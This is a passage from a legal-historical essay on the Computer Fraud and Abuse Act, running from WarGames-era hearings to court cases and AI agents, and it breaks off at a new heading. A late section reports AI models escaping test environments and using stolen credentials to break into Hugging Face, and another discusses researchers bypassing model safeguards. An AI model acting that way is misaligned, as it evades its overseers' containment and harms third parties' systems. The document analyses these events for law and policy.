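The most direct study of the question is Hollinger and Lanza-Kaduce's *Process of Criminalization* (1988), which reviews state and federal laws and concludes that the news media were crucial. Reporters supplied the figures on how common computer crime was and helped define what should be done about it. The study found no organized opposition and little involvement by interest groups. The reformers were individual legislators, such as Nelson, and computer crime experts, such as Donn Parker.

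The study's finding about opposition needs some qualification in the federal case. Milton Wessel, the computer service companies' lawyer, had opposed new crimes in 1982, and the Justice Department was still unsure in November 1983, but neither campaigned against the bills. With so little resistance, moderate publicity could have a large effect. The study also covers newspapers and television news, so it supports a large role for publicity without showing that the film was responsible for most of it.

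The Office of Technology Assessment reached a similar view in 1986. It attributed "some of the motivation to finally take action" to the attention given to hackers, but treated gaps in existing law as the main reason for legislation. It also thought people had often exaggerated the hacker issue. In many of the incidents it examined, the intruders had done little damage or simple precautions would have kept them out. Victims' estimates of their losses could include the cost of bad publicity, or of security measures they should already have had. The office saw signs of more serious hacking, including reports of organized crime, but like Glickman's subcommittee it considered dishonest employees a much greater risk.

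### Did publicity make Congress act sooner?

The first of the nine bills to become law was Wyden's H.R. 3075, which predated the film. The House committee approved it in October 1983, and both chambers had passed it by the end of June 1984. Renamed the Small Business Computer Security and Education Act of 1984, it set up a council to advise the Small Business Administration on computer crime and provided information to companies, but it created no criminal offenses.

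Wyden had asked for a "fast track" and told the subcommittee that his bill would not "put anybody behind bars". This made it easy to support, and 23 more members had signed on as sponsors by October. When the Senate took it up on 24 May 1984, a senator put a series of newspaper articles into the Congressional Record, including "Hackers Ignore Consequences of Their High-Tech Joy Rides" and "Security Is Often an Afterthought". None of the article titles indexed under computers that year mentions *WarGames*, though some of the articles may.

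Nelson's bill, H.R. 1092, did much worse. It had the longest history of any bill before Congress and the most testimony behind it, so it should have benefited most if publicity had been enough to pass a computer crime law. Don Edwards's subcommittee held another hearing on it, together with Coughlin's and Mica's bills, on 18 November 1983, and members spoke for it on the House floor the following March, but it did not become law.

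The criminal law that did pass came from Hughes, who chaired a different subcommittee and was determined to legislate. *Computer Crime Legislation* (1984), a White House memorandum of 16 April by the lawyer John Roberts, passed on the Justice Department's request for quick clearance of its own computer crime bill. The department had been undecided the previous November, but it now had a draft and was in a hurry because Hughes planned to have his subcommittee vote on his version on 26 April unless the administration's arrived first.

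Hughes also had two advantages that had nothing to do with the film. The Justice Department wanted his credit card provisions, and his computer provisions became law as part of the October spending measure. A Tiki-Toki timeline of the law, which is not authoritative, dates the introduction of H.R. 5616 to 8 May 1984. If that date is correct, the House passed the bill in eleven weeks, after Congress had failed for six years to pass any of its predecessors.

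The best evidence that publicity helped comes from the reasons for those six years of failure. *Federal Computer Legislation Status Report*, an article from October 1984, attributed the failure to disputes over terms, disagreements among lawyers and legislators, the administration's wish to limit the federal bureaucracy, and a lack of hard data. It also said that press reports of hacking were nevertheless making Congress more interested. Most of the obstacles remained when the Act passed that month. Nobody had settled the definitions, and the Senate objected to one of the three offenses. The American Bar Association's June survey had improved the data somewhat, and a member put part of the survey into the Record on the day the House voted.

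Publicity probably made Congress act sooner, since so few of the original objections had been answered, but it is impossible to say how much sooner. The film's own share is smaller, because the 414s gave members a real case to ask about from August 1983, and Hughes could have used the credit card provisions and the spending measure without either the film or the 414s. Two years later, the Senate Judiciary Committee attributed its growing concern to the spread of computers in homes and businesses and to mounting evidence that existing laws were insufficient. Both reasons were true, though a committee would naturally prefer to cite them rather than a film.

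### Where the wording came from

The central idea of both laws, that a person needs authorization to use a computer, was older than *WarGames*. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, Ribicoff's bill already listed the "unauthorized use" of computer facilities among its offenses. Some state laws also depended on authorization, as Susan Nycum told the 1982 hearing.

The Ribicoff and Nelson bills were aimed mainly at people who used a computer to steal, defraud or do damage. Hughes drafted his bill to concentrate on trespass, meaning unauthorized access to particular kinds of information, rather than the "mere use" of a computer to commit some other crime. This is the change that the film could most plausibly have influenced. David Lightman and the 414s, both mentioned in the House report on Hughes's bill, did not steal money, so a law against fraud fits them badly.

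But the idea of trespass also predated the film. Parker used the word for teenagers' intrusions in 1982. After Neal Patrick testified, Floyd Clarke of the FBI told Glickman that federal law did not necessarily cover such intrusions. The film may have made this gap easier to see, but the 414s made it a practical problem for the FBI.

The clause on medical care in the 1986 law is clearly connected to the Sloan-Kettering break-in. No passage in either Act has a comparable connection to *WarGames*. Neither deals with automatic dialing, back doors or machines that control weapons.

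Michalowski and Pfuhl explain the laws differently. They found that the rush of state legislation did not lead to a matching rise in prosecutions, and concluded that legislators had not acted only because prosecutors needed new laws. In their view, computerized information was a new kind of value that property law did not yet cover. They also argue that computers threatened established relationships between power and knowledge, and that the laws helped preserve those relationships.

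The part about property fits the court cases described at the 1982 hearing, in which theft laws did not cover data and computer time. It also fits Florida's pioneering statute, which created a class of offenses against intellectual property. The federal laws fit the theory less well, since the 1984 Act centered on access to information, and in 1986 the Senate committee refused to treat computer time as something stolen.

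The low number of prosecutions could also have other explanations. Florida's prosecutors, for example, had usually found the ordinary theft law sufficient. Hollinger and Lanza-Kaduce see the laws as largely symbolic, an attempt to teach a new generation of computer users that the old ideas of property and privacy still applied. The Senate committee hoped in 1986 that people would stop thinking of computer crimes as harmless pranks, which supports their reading. A legislator could easily have wanted to protect property, educate teenagers and respond to the news all at once.

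In *"The WarGames Scenario"* (2008), Stephanie Ricker Schulte gives the film a larger role. She argues that it was the first widely seen portrayal of what became the internet, and that it presented computer networks as both a toy for teenagers and a weapon that could destroy the world. Reporters then asked whether the scenario could really happen. In her account, this encouraged people to see teenagers and their new technology as immature and in need of parental control, which the government could provide.

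Schulte describes a sequence that starts with *WarGames* and continues with the hearings, the showing of the film and the first legislation. The dates of the bills are evidence against the view that the legislation began with the film. Her argument that the film changed how people framed the issue is stronger. Before the film's release in June 1983, witnesses talked mostly about programmers, clerks and consultants, and Parker was the exception in bringing up teenagers. Afterwards, members and reporters discussed the subject in terms of teenage hackers, despite the official findings about employees.

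### Can a film change opinions about policy?

The history of one law cannot show what would have happened without the film. Researchers can at least test whether fiction changes people's opinions by comparing people who have just seen a story, or been reminded of one, with people who have not.

*Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), by Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, reports a survey experiment on weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners against these weapons call them "killer robots", and some of their critics say that public opposition comes from films such as *The Terminator*. Young and Carpenter asked people about their film viewing and their views on the weapons, and varied whether the survey reminded them of science fiction. People who had watched more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to the weapons. The reminders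 mattered mainly for these frequent viewers, not for the public as a whole.

The correlation between viewing and opposition does not show that films cause opposition, since people who already distrust machines may also enjoy films about them. The reminders are better evidence because Young and Carpenter controlled who received them. This let them test whether mentioning a familiar story affects people's answers, and a member of Congress who mentions *WarGames* at a hearing is doing something similar. The result suggests that such a reference most affects people who know the genre well.

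Calvert Jones and Celia Paris tested the effect of dystopian stories in *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018). They randomly assigned people to read and watch parts of *The Hunger Games* or *Divergent*, in which young people rebel against unjust governments, or to a group that saw neither. Those who had seen the dystopian stories were about eight percentage points more likely to say that radical acts such as violent protest and armed rebellion could be justified. In a further experiment, violent scenes from an action film without the political theme did not have the same effect. But Jones and Paris measured a general attitude soon after people had seen the material, and did not ask about any particular law.

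On 20 November 1983, the year *WarGames* came out, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. The broadcast was a large real-world test of whether a film can change political attitudes. William Adams and colleagues compared opinion polls from just before and just after it in *Before and After "The Day After"* (1986), and found almost no change. Most viewers already believed that a nuclear war would be terrible, and the film did not show which policy would prevent one.

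These studies suggest that fiction can affect some opinions under some conditions, but they give no reason to expect a single film to change public opinion on a whole policy. They also tested ordinary citizens. A committee chairman may schedule a hearing because reporters are interested in a subject, without changing his own mind, and the experiments cannot detect that kind of influence.

### Three later scares

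Congress has had several similar episodes since then. On 9 June 1993 a House subcommittee chaired by Edward Markey of Massachusetts questioned Emmanuel Goldstein, the editor of the hacker magazine *2600*, about telephone fraud and network security. Goldstein's *Sen. Markey Tirade against "hackers"* (1994) reproduces the transcript with an angry introduction in which he admits he is biased. (Markey was then a representative, despite the title.) Goldstein complained that the members had already decided his magazine was a manual for criminals.

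Donald Delaney of the New York State Police came close to saying the same thing at the hearing. He acknowledged that the First Amendment protected publications like *2600*, but he proposed a ban on giving minors manuals on how to commit crimes, just as it was illegal to give them pornography. John Haugh, a telecommunications consultant, estimated that telephone fraud cost $4 billion to $5 billion a year. He blamed nearly everyone involved, including manufacturers who sold office telephone systems with three-digit codes that an intruder could break in a few minutes. He thought the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) could use its existing power over equipment to require better security.

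Goldstein played the tone that made a pay phone register a quarter, first from a device called a red box and then from an ordinary tape recorder. He argued that banning the box would achieve little because the weakness was in the telephone system. He had also brought a device that could pick up private cell phone calls, but did not switch it on because that would have been a federal crime. He wanted the calls themselves to be secure, instead of relying on a law against listening to them. Congress did not enact Delaney's ban.

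Two years later Congress took up pornography on the internet. Senator James Exon of Nebraska proposed the Communications Decency Act, which made it a crime to send "indecent" material to minors online or to display "patently offensive" material where they could see it. He collected printed examples in a blue binder and invited other senators to look through it. On 14 June 1995 the Senate voted 84 to 16 to add his proposal to a large telecommunications bill.

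Time magazine's "Cyberporn" cover story, which people often connect with this law, was dated 3 July, nearly three weeks after the Senate's vote. It relied on a study in which Marty Rimm, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, reported that 83.5 percent of the pictures in certain online discussion groups were pornographic. Critics soon showed that this figure could not be applied to the internet as a whole. The Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing on the subject, held on 24 July, also came after the vote. As with *WarGames*, the most famous publicity came too late to have started the legislation, though it may have helped sustain support for it until President Clinton signed it in February 1996.

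In June 1997 the Supreme Court struck down both provisions in *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union*. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that their vague terms would suppress a great deal of speech that adults had a right to send and receive, and that Congress had not shown why less restrictive methods would fail. He also remarked on how little the committees had examined the provisions. Another part of the same law survived, an amendment by Wyden and Christopher Cox of California that protected online services from being treated as the publisher of what their users wrote.

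The response to the asteroid scare of 1998 was more successful. *Deep Impact*, a film about a comet on course for Earth, opened on 8 May. A House subcommittee held a hearing called "Asteroids: Perils and Opportunities" on 21 May, and *Armageddon*, about an asteroid, opened on 1 July. Congress had asked NASA to study the danger in 1990, a group of astronomers had proposed a telescope survey in 1992, and a comet's impact on Jupiter in July 1994 had renewed interest. In 1998 NASA committed to finding 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids larger than a kilometer within ten years, and in 2011 it reported that astronomers had found more than 90 percent of them. Congress passed no law in 1998, though in 2005 it passed one that set NASA a target for smaller objects.

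The level of alarm does not explain why these cases turned out so differently, since a film about the end of the world is at least as frightening as a magazine cover. In 1998 astronomers already had a plan with a measurable goal. The plan restricted nobody, and NASA could carry it out without a new statute. Exon's proposal restricted speech, and senators voted on it before any committee had tested its terms against the evidence. Delaney's ban would have raised the same constitutional problem, while Haugh's remedies were mostly a matter for the FCC and the telephone companies.

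A hurried procedure did not by itself make a law fail. Congress attached the 1984 Act to a much larger bill, as it later did with the Communications Decency Act. But nobody has a constitutional right to enter somebody else's computer, and the 1984 Act covered only a few kinds of information and government computers. Mistakes in the Act therefore did less harm, and Congress was able to correct several of them in 1986.

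## What the law's broad wording did in later cases

The 1984 Act protected government computers and a few kinds of secret or financial information, so its vague terms could do only limited harm. Congress removed that limit with amendments in 1994, 1996, 2001 and 2008, which extended the law to almost every device on a network but did not define "access" or "authorization".

### From bank records to any networked device

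Under the 1986 law, the damage offense covered a private company's computer only if the intruder used computers in more than one state. A hacker who attacked a telephone switch in his own state could therefore disrupt calls across the country without committing a federal crime, as the Senate Judiciary Committee explained in its 1996 report. Congress dealt with this in 1994 by extending the damage offense to any computer used in interstate commerce or communications. The 1994 amendments also covered insiders who did damage, and they allowed victims to sue.

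But the new wording replaced the old list of covered computers, so a government or bank computer with no interstate connections lost its protection against damage, even if it held classified files. Congress corrected this mistake in 1996 with a new term, "protected computer", which covers government and bank computers as well as any computer used in interstate or foreign commerce or communications.

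Another change in 1996 had larger consequences. The offense that had covered bank records and credit files since 1984 now covered any information on a protected computer, provided the intruder communicated across a state or national border. The committee explained that merely reading information counted as "obtaining" it. An intruder can hardly look around in a computer without reading something, so simple trespass on a private company's computer became a federal crime. A first offense was a misdemeanor, unless the information was worth more than $5,000 or the offender acted for profit or to further another crime or a tort (a civil wrong, such as defamation).

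In October 2001, six weeks after the September 11 attacks, the USA PATRIOT Act extended the law to computers in other countries if their use affected American commerce or communications. It also raised the maximum sentence for a first offense of intentional damage from five years to ten. The Identity Theft Enforcement and Restitution Act of 2008 removed the requirement that the intruder communicate across a border, and it extended the definition of "protected computer" to any computer "affecting" interstate commerce. Courts read that wording to mean that a law reaches as far as Congress's power over commerce allows.

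After 2008, the hero of *WarGames* would have committed at least a federal misdemeanor by changing his school grades, which neither of the earlier laws covered.

Congress did not expect many more prosecutions. In an estimate printed in the 1996 report, the budget office put convictions for the existing computer crimes at fewer than 50 people a year and predicted no significant increase. Most of the early decisions that extended the law's reach came from civil suits rather than prosecutions.

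### A broken barrier or a broken rule

Kerr's *Cybercrime's Scope* distinguishes two ways a person can use a computer without authorization. He can get past a technical barrier, for example by typing a stolen password, or he can break a rule, such as a term in the contract that an internet provider's customers must accept.

Companies that sued their competitors under the 1994 amendments persuaded several courts that breaking a rule was enough to make access unauthorized. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2000), a court held that a company had gained unauthorized access by running a search robot on a website against the owner's explicit wishes. In *EF Cultural Travel v. Explorica* (2001), a travel company had breached a contract by using a rival's confidential information to collect data from the rival's public website. Kerr pointed out that courts usually apply civil rulings on a statute to criminal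 cases as well. Few people read the terms of the websites they use, so millions of Americans could have become criminals without knowing it. Kerr wanted courts to find unauthorized access only when someone had broken through a technical barrier, and to treat violations of a website's terms as a matter for contract law.

Thaw (2013), in *Criminalizing Hacking, not Dating*, objected that this would protect computer owners too little. He thought private lawsuits were a poor deterrent, and that owners should be able to post the electronic equivalent of a "no trespassing" sign, backed by criminal law. He proposed changing the intent requirement. Prosecutors would have to show that the user should reasonably have known that a term of service forbade the act, and that the user was furthering either a listed computer crime or something already illegal. Lying on a dating website would then not be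 a crime, even if the site's terms forbade it.

Both proposals would still punish a stranger who guesses a password. They differ mostly over people who misuse a computer they are allowed to use, the group for whom the Senate committee had rewritten the law in 1986.

### Morris, Drew and Swartz

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program, or worm, onto the internet on 2 November 1988. His father was the Bell Laboratories scientist who had told Glickman's subcommittee in 1983 that he could not tell whether "mere intrusion" was a crime. The worm got into computers by guessing passwords and through flaws in two common programs, a mail program and one for looking up users. It checked whether each computer already had a copy. Morris worried that owners would make their computers falsely report one, so he programmed the worm to copy itself anyway one time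 in seven. That was far too often, and computers at universities and military sites slowed down or crashed. Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

A jury convicted Morris under the CFAA's damage offense, and a federal appeals court upheld the conviction in 1991. Morris argued that he had not intended any damage, but the court held that he only had to intend the unauthorized access, which settled a question the 1986 text had left open. He also argued that he had at most exceeded his authorization, because he had accounts at several of the universities. The court answered that he had used the mail and lookup programs for purposes unrelated to their intended function, and that the worm had reached computers where he had no account. The judges saw no need to define "authorization" for the jury, because they considered the word "of common usage, without any technical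 or ambiguous meaning". The worm had guessed passwords, so the outcome would probably have been the same under Kerr's test. Morris received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

The case against Lori Drew involved no technical barrier. In 2006 Drew, a mother in Missouri, helped set up an account on the social network MySpace for an invented 16-year-old boy. The supposed boy befriended a 13-year-old neighbor, Megan Meier, and then turned on her, and Megan killed herself. Missouri prosecutors found no law under which they could charge Drew. Federal prosecutors in Los Angeles, where MySpace had its servers, charged her under the CFAA because MySpace's terms required users to give truthful information. They made the charges felonies by alleging that she had meant to commit a tort, the intentional infliction of emotional distress.

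In November 2008 the jury rejected the felony charges but convicted Drew of misdemeanors. Judge George Wu overturned the verdict the following year. He accepted that deliberately breaking a website's terms could count as unauthorized access under the law's wording. But he held that the law would be unconstitutionally vague if that alone were enough to convict someone, because ordinary people do not expect a breach of contract to be a crime and the website's owner would in effect decide what was criminal.

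In late 2010 and early 2011, Aaron Swartz, a programmer who campaigned for open access to research, used the network of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to download more than four million articles from JSTOR, a digital library of academic journals. MIT let visitors use its network, and anyone on the network could read JSTOR. When JSTOR and MIT blocked his laptop, Swartz changed the addresses that identified it, and he later connected it directly to the network in a wiring closet. JSTOR settled with him and did not want a prosecution, but a federal indictment in September 2012 charged him with 13 felonies under the CFAA and the wire fraud statute. He declined prosecutors' offer of a plea agreement with a sentence of about six months. He killed himself on 11 January 2013, before trial, and the government dropped the charges.

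Swartz's case is harder than Drew's, although many people remember it as a prosecution for breaking terms of service. Swartz repeatedly got around blocks aimed at his computer, and a court might have treated those blocks as technical barriers. The more obvious problem was the number of serious charges he faced for downloading articles he was mostly entitled to read one at a time. Representative Zoe Lofgren of California responded with Aaron's Law, a bill that would have narrowed the definition of unauthorized access to getting around technical barriers. Congress did not pass it.

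### Nosal and Van Buren

Employers and the Justice Department also used the CFAA against employees who misused information they were allowed to see. David Nosal left the executive search firm Korn/Ferry in 2004 to start a competing business. He persuaded former colleagues who still had access to send him names and contact details from the firm's confidential database. Company policy prohibited this, so prosecutors argued that the colleagues had exceeded their authorized access and that Nosal had helped them.

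In 2012 the full Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected this argument by nine votes to two. Chief Judge Alex Kozinski wrote that the phrase covered people who obtained information they were not allowed to have, but not people who used permitted information for a forbidden purpose. Otherwise, he reasoned, an employee who played games on a work computer, or a short man who called himself tall on a dating website, might be a criminal. But after the colleagues left the company, they got back into the database with a current employee's password, and in 2016 the same court upheld Nosal's conviction for that.

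Thaw reported that the appeals courts had split by 2013. The Fifth and Seventh Circuits let private agreements define authorized access, while the Fourth and Ninth did not. The same act by an employee could therefore be a federal crime in Texas but not in California.

The Supreme Court settled part of the dispute in *Van Buren v. United States* on 3 June 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had agreed to look up a license plate in a state database for about $5,000 from a man who was working with the FBI. He ran the search on his patrol car's computer with his own password, but his department allowed searches only for police work. A jury convicted him under the CFAA, and he received 18 months in prison.

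The Court reversed the conviction by six votes to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion relied on the word "so" in the 1986 definition, which covers information that a person "is not entitled so to obtain". She read "so" as referring to the method of obtaining the information, which was using a computer the person was authorized to access. Van Buren was entitled to get license plate records from that computer, so his reason for getting them didn't matter. She called this a "gates-up-or-down" test, because a person either may enter a given part of the computer or may not. The government's reading, she wrote, would criminalize "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity".

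Barrett also pointed out that in 1986 Congress had removed the 1984 Act's words about forbidden purposes. Thirty-five years later, the Court effectively sided with Senators Mathias and Leahy, who had seen that change as more than a simplification. Chief Justice John Roberts, one of the three dissenters, had reviewed the Justice Department's testimony on computer crime as a young White House lawyer in 1983.

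In a footnote, the Court left Kerr's question open, declining to decide whether only a technical barrier can make access unauthorized or whether a contract or policy can too. Under the ruling, an employee who opens permitted files for a bad reason does not violate the CFAA, but someone who enters a website despite terms barring him from it might.

### The policy of 2022

The Justice Department responded on 19 May 2022 with a new policy on when federal prosecutors should bring charges under the CFAA. Under the policy, prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, which means testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, with the results used mainly to make that kind of product or service safer. Looking for flaws in order to extort money from the owner does not qualify. Prosecutors also should not bring charges based only on breaches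 of a website's terms such as embellishing a dating profile or opening a fictional account on a job or housing site. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, helped develop the department's approach to good-faith security research, according to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026).

The Justice Department's policy on good-faith research protects researchers less than a statute would. Researchers cannot enforce it in court, and a later attorney general can withdraw it. State prosecutors do not have to follow it, and some state laws, including California's, are broader than the CFAA. Companies can still sue. The department also decides what counts as good faith, so researchers cannot be sure the policy covers their work until after they have done it.

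### Ohm's Superuser

In *The Myth of the Superuser* (2008), Paul Ohm, then a law professor at the University of Colorado, argued that the law became so broad because debates about computer crime revolve around the "Superuser", a mythical intruder who can get past any barrier and find any loophole. In his account, legislators fear that a narrow law will let this intruder go free. Their example is the man who wrote the "I LOVE YOU" virus, whom the Philippines could not punish because its law did not cover what he had done. Legislators therefore write laws broad enough for any conceivable attack, and prosecutors use these laws against ordinary people.

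Ohm argued that such intruders are usually too rare to matter. He cited a study that attributed 60 percent of reported losses of personal records to mismanagement by organizations and only 31 percent to hackers. He saw computer security experts as part of the problem because they were poor at telling likely harms from unlikely ones. He proposed a presumption against new laws designed to stop the Superuser. This is the reverse of the precautionary principle, which favors acting against a serious danger before the evidence is complete.

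The record of the CFAA partly supports Ohm. According to Thaw, William Hughes described the law's main target in 1986 as the "technologically sophisticated" criminal. Ohm singled out a 1996 Senate report for its hacker stories. In one, a 16-year-old in Britain got into an Air Force laboratory in New York. In another, a young man in Buenos Aires used Harvard's computers to reach the Defense Department and NASA. The month after Ohm's article appeared, prosecutors charged Lori Drew. Drew and Van Buren needed no technical skill, and Nosal's colleagues needed only a password.

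Fear of hackers can explain why Congress kept returning to the law much better than it explains which clauses caused trouble. The committee extended the offense of obtaining information, the broadest provision of 1996, mainly to protect privacy, since the law had not covered information on most civilian and state computers. It was also worried about government employees with ordinary skills who looked up confidential records. The idea that breaking a contract could be a computer crime came largely from companies in civil suits.

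Prosecutors also needed a law against real intrusions, such as the Morris worm. The wire fraud statute did not fit an intruder who only looked around.

In 1996 Congress amended the law to make extortion by threats to computers a crime. The committee imagined hackers who would "encrypt a database and then demand money for the decoding key". Such ransomware attacks later became common, and have hit hospitals, schools and pipelines. In 2025 a London hospital trust said that one such attack, on its blood-testing provider, had contributed to a patient's death.

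Ohm's presumption, applied strictly, might have blocked the extortion clause. But he allowed an exception for a few powerful intruders who cause a large share of the harm or build tools for less skilled people, and ransomware gangs do both. The clause also caused few problems because it covered only people who made threats to get money or something else of value. A presumption against vague prohibitions would have prevented most of the CFAA's problems while still allowing the extortion offense.

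### Shopping agents and the meaning of "access"

AI agents, which use software and other tools to carry out multi-step tasks, have revived questions about both undefined terms. The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, whose assistant can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorize such products, and Perplexity declined to label the assistant's visits in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block them, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the CFAA and California's computer crime law.

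Amazon relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit case about a company that used the passwords of willing Facebook members to collect their data in one place. As Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains, the court held that Facebook could withdraw its permission even though the members consented, and that access after a cease-and-desist letter was unauthorized. In March 2026, a district court accepted the comparison and granted a preliminary injunction that would have kept the assistant off Amazon while the case continued.

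The appeal judges were less certain. According to a news report on Stockopedia, an investors' website, Judge John Hinderaker said at the hearing that the 1986 law was "not really built" for AI and asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key that Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers.

On 4 August 2026 the court lifted the injunction. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) explains that the judges held that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers at all, because the customer had, so the decision did not depend on whether the access was authorized. The assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor, because Amazon's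 theory might have made Amazon's own customers criminals. They limited the ruling to this assistant, this website and the facts before them. A month later the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block the assistant (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

The decision moves the risk to the customer, at least in theory. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) makes this point in its subtitle, "Your AI Agent Can't Violate Hacking Law. But You Might." The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, expected courts to examine how much an AI company helps its users, because at some undefined point the company would become the one gaining access. The assistant already depends on both the customer and instructions from Perplexity's servers, so a court could reach a different result for a more independent agent.

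Amazon has since turned to contract law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. It had also begun to block Muse, an assistant made by Meta, and to warn customers that unauthorized agents violated its conditions of use. This roughly matches the division Kerr proposed in 2003, in which owners rely on technical blocks and use contract law for broken promises.

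### Break-ins that nobody ordered

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI systems had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The system was looking for information it needed for its task. Anthropic, Meta and Google later disclosed break-ins by their own models, according to ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026).

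The CFAA would almost certainly cover a person who did the same thing. But the law punishes intentional or knowing access, and the Justice Department's manual requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. Nobody at the companies had told the models to break into anything. Bailey told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today". FBI director Kash Patel suggested to Congress that the bureau would focus on people who created models to commit crimes.

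Morris's worm is the closest precedent because it also did more than its author expected. It is of limited help to prosecutors, though, because Morris intended the worm to enter other people's computers, even if he didn't intend the damage. The ruling on Amazon gives prosecutors some help, since it suggests that a person or company using an AI tool is responsible for the tool's access, and OpenAI was using its own model, but they would still be missing the element of intent.

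Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI, told Johnson that this defense would weaken with each incident. The first company could say it had not known what its model might do, but after several break-ins, other companies could not. Jack Nelson, security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the developer to somebody who keeps a tiger without locking its cage. Both arguments describe recklessness or negligence better than intent. The CFAA punishes reckless and even accidental damage, but only if the trespass itself was intentional.

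Ohm, now at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing in the autumn of 2026 that the reports on the OpenAI incident would "read like a criminal indictment" if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". This is consistent with his 2008 article, which was about laws written for mostly imaginary intruders, whereas these break-ins had happened. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators". Bailey doubted that such a change would help, because laws of this kind are supposed to apply to any technology.

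### Researchers who test AI models

An outside researcher who tests an AI model has a weaker defense than a company whose agent escapes, because the researcher acts deliberately. The researcher's risk depends on where the model runs. Someone who downloads a model and tests it on their own computer doesn't access anyone else's machine. But the leading commercial models run on their developers' computers, and the developers' terms commonly forbid users from bypassing the safeguards.

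After *Van Buren*, a customer who breaks such a term while using a valid account probably commits no federal crime, although the Court's footnote leaves some doubt. The legal risk is greater if the developer closes the account and the researcher opens another under a different name, because that looks more like *Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit distinguished in the Amazon case but did not overrule. It is also unclear whether a safeguard inside a model is a barrier in Kerr's sense. A prompt that makes a chatbot reveal another customer's files arguably opens a closed part of the computer, but a prompt that makes it give forbidden advice does not.

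The Justice Department's 2022 policy protects the search for a "security flaw", which would include leaked customer files but may not include a test of whether a model deceives its users or discriminates against job applicants. Researchers who wanted to create fake profiles to test hiring websites for discrimination brought a case over the CFAA, and in 2020 a federal judge in Washington held that breaking a site's terms in this way did not violate the law. Other courts do not have to follow that ruling.

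Researchers are therefore more likely to face a lawsuit or a closed account than prison. Still, even a small risk of a serious charge may lead them to avoid a project. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and other supporters signed an open letter asking AI companies to promise not to sue or suspend people who test their models in good faith. The ACLU (2026) told the Ninth Circuit in the Amazon case that applying the CFAA to Perplexity's assistant would discourage journalism and research that depend on automated tools.

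During a test, an AI agent with an internet connection can reach computers that belong to neither the researcher nor the developer. The developer can authorize an outsider to attack its own model, but it cannot authorize access to another company's computers, such as Hugging Face's.

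## Films, demonstrations and alarm in AI hearings since 2023

By the time OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, congressional committees had been hearing warnings about AI for more than three years. Many of the dangers had not happened yet, so members and witnesses tried to make them vivid with a cloned voice, film clips, comparisons with the atom bomb and the results of laboratory tests.

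### A cloned voice in the Senate

Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut opened a hearing on 16 May 2023 by playing a short speech, in what sounded like his own voice, on the harm done when technology outpaces regulation. According to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), voice-cloning software trained on his Senate speeches had produced the audio, and OpenAI's ChatGPT had written the words when asked how he would open the hearing.

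Blumenthal, who chaired the committee's technology subcommittee, admitted that the recording might seem humorous. But he had wondered what would have happened if he had asked the software to endorse Vladimir Putin's leadership or Ukraine's surrender, and it had complied. He said that this "would have been really frightening".

Dan Glickman's subcommittee had shown its clip from *WarGames* forty years earlier for a similar reason. The clip showed actors, so the members needed witnesses such as Neal Patrick to tell them how real break-ins worked. The cloned voice demonstrated the technology itself, so nobody in the room needed an expert to confirm that voices could be cloned. But it did not show how often criminals cloned voices or how much damage they did, and it had nothing to do with the loss of millions of jobs, which Blumenthal called "perhaps the biggest nightmare".

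Senator Richard Blumenthal told his colleagues that recent advances in AI were "no longer fantasies of science fiction". At the next hearing he reminded them of the cloned voice and said that the future "is not science fiction or fantasy", according to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. Both times he mentioned fiction to answer people who might dismiss the risks as fictional.

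Other senators talked about older technologies. Josh Hawley of Missouri, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, asked whether AI would be like the printing press, which spread knowledge and power widely, or like the atom bomb, and said nobody in the room knew. Richard Durbin of Illinois, who chaired the full committee, mentioned the old telephones in the television comedy *Seinfeld* and warned that Congress was badly suited to rapid change, since the Senate's purpose was to "slow things down" and not react to public sentiment.

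Blumenthal said Congress had failed to act on social media and now had an obligation to act on AI "before the threats and the risks become real". President Biden also thought the government had been late on social media, and a House member repeated the argument at a hearing in 2025. The comparison was persuasive because members could remember their own inaction. It is less useful for deciding what to do about AI, because it shows that waiting can do harm, but not which early law would have worked.

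### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

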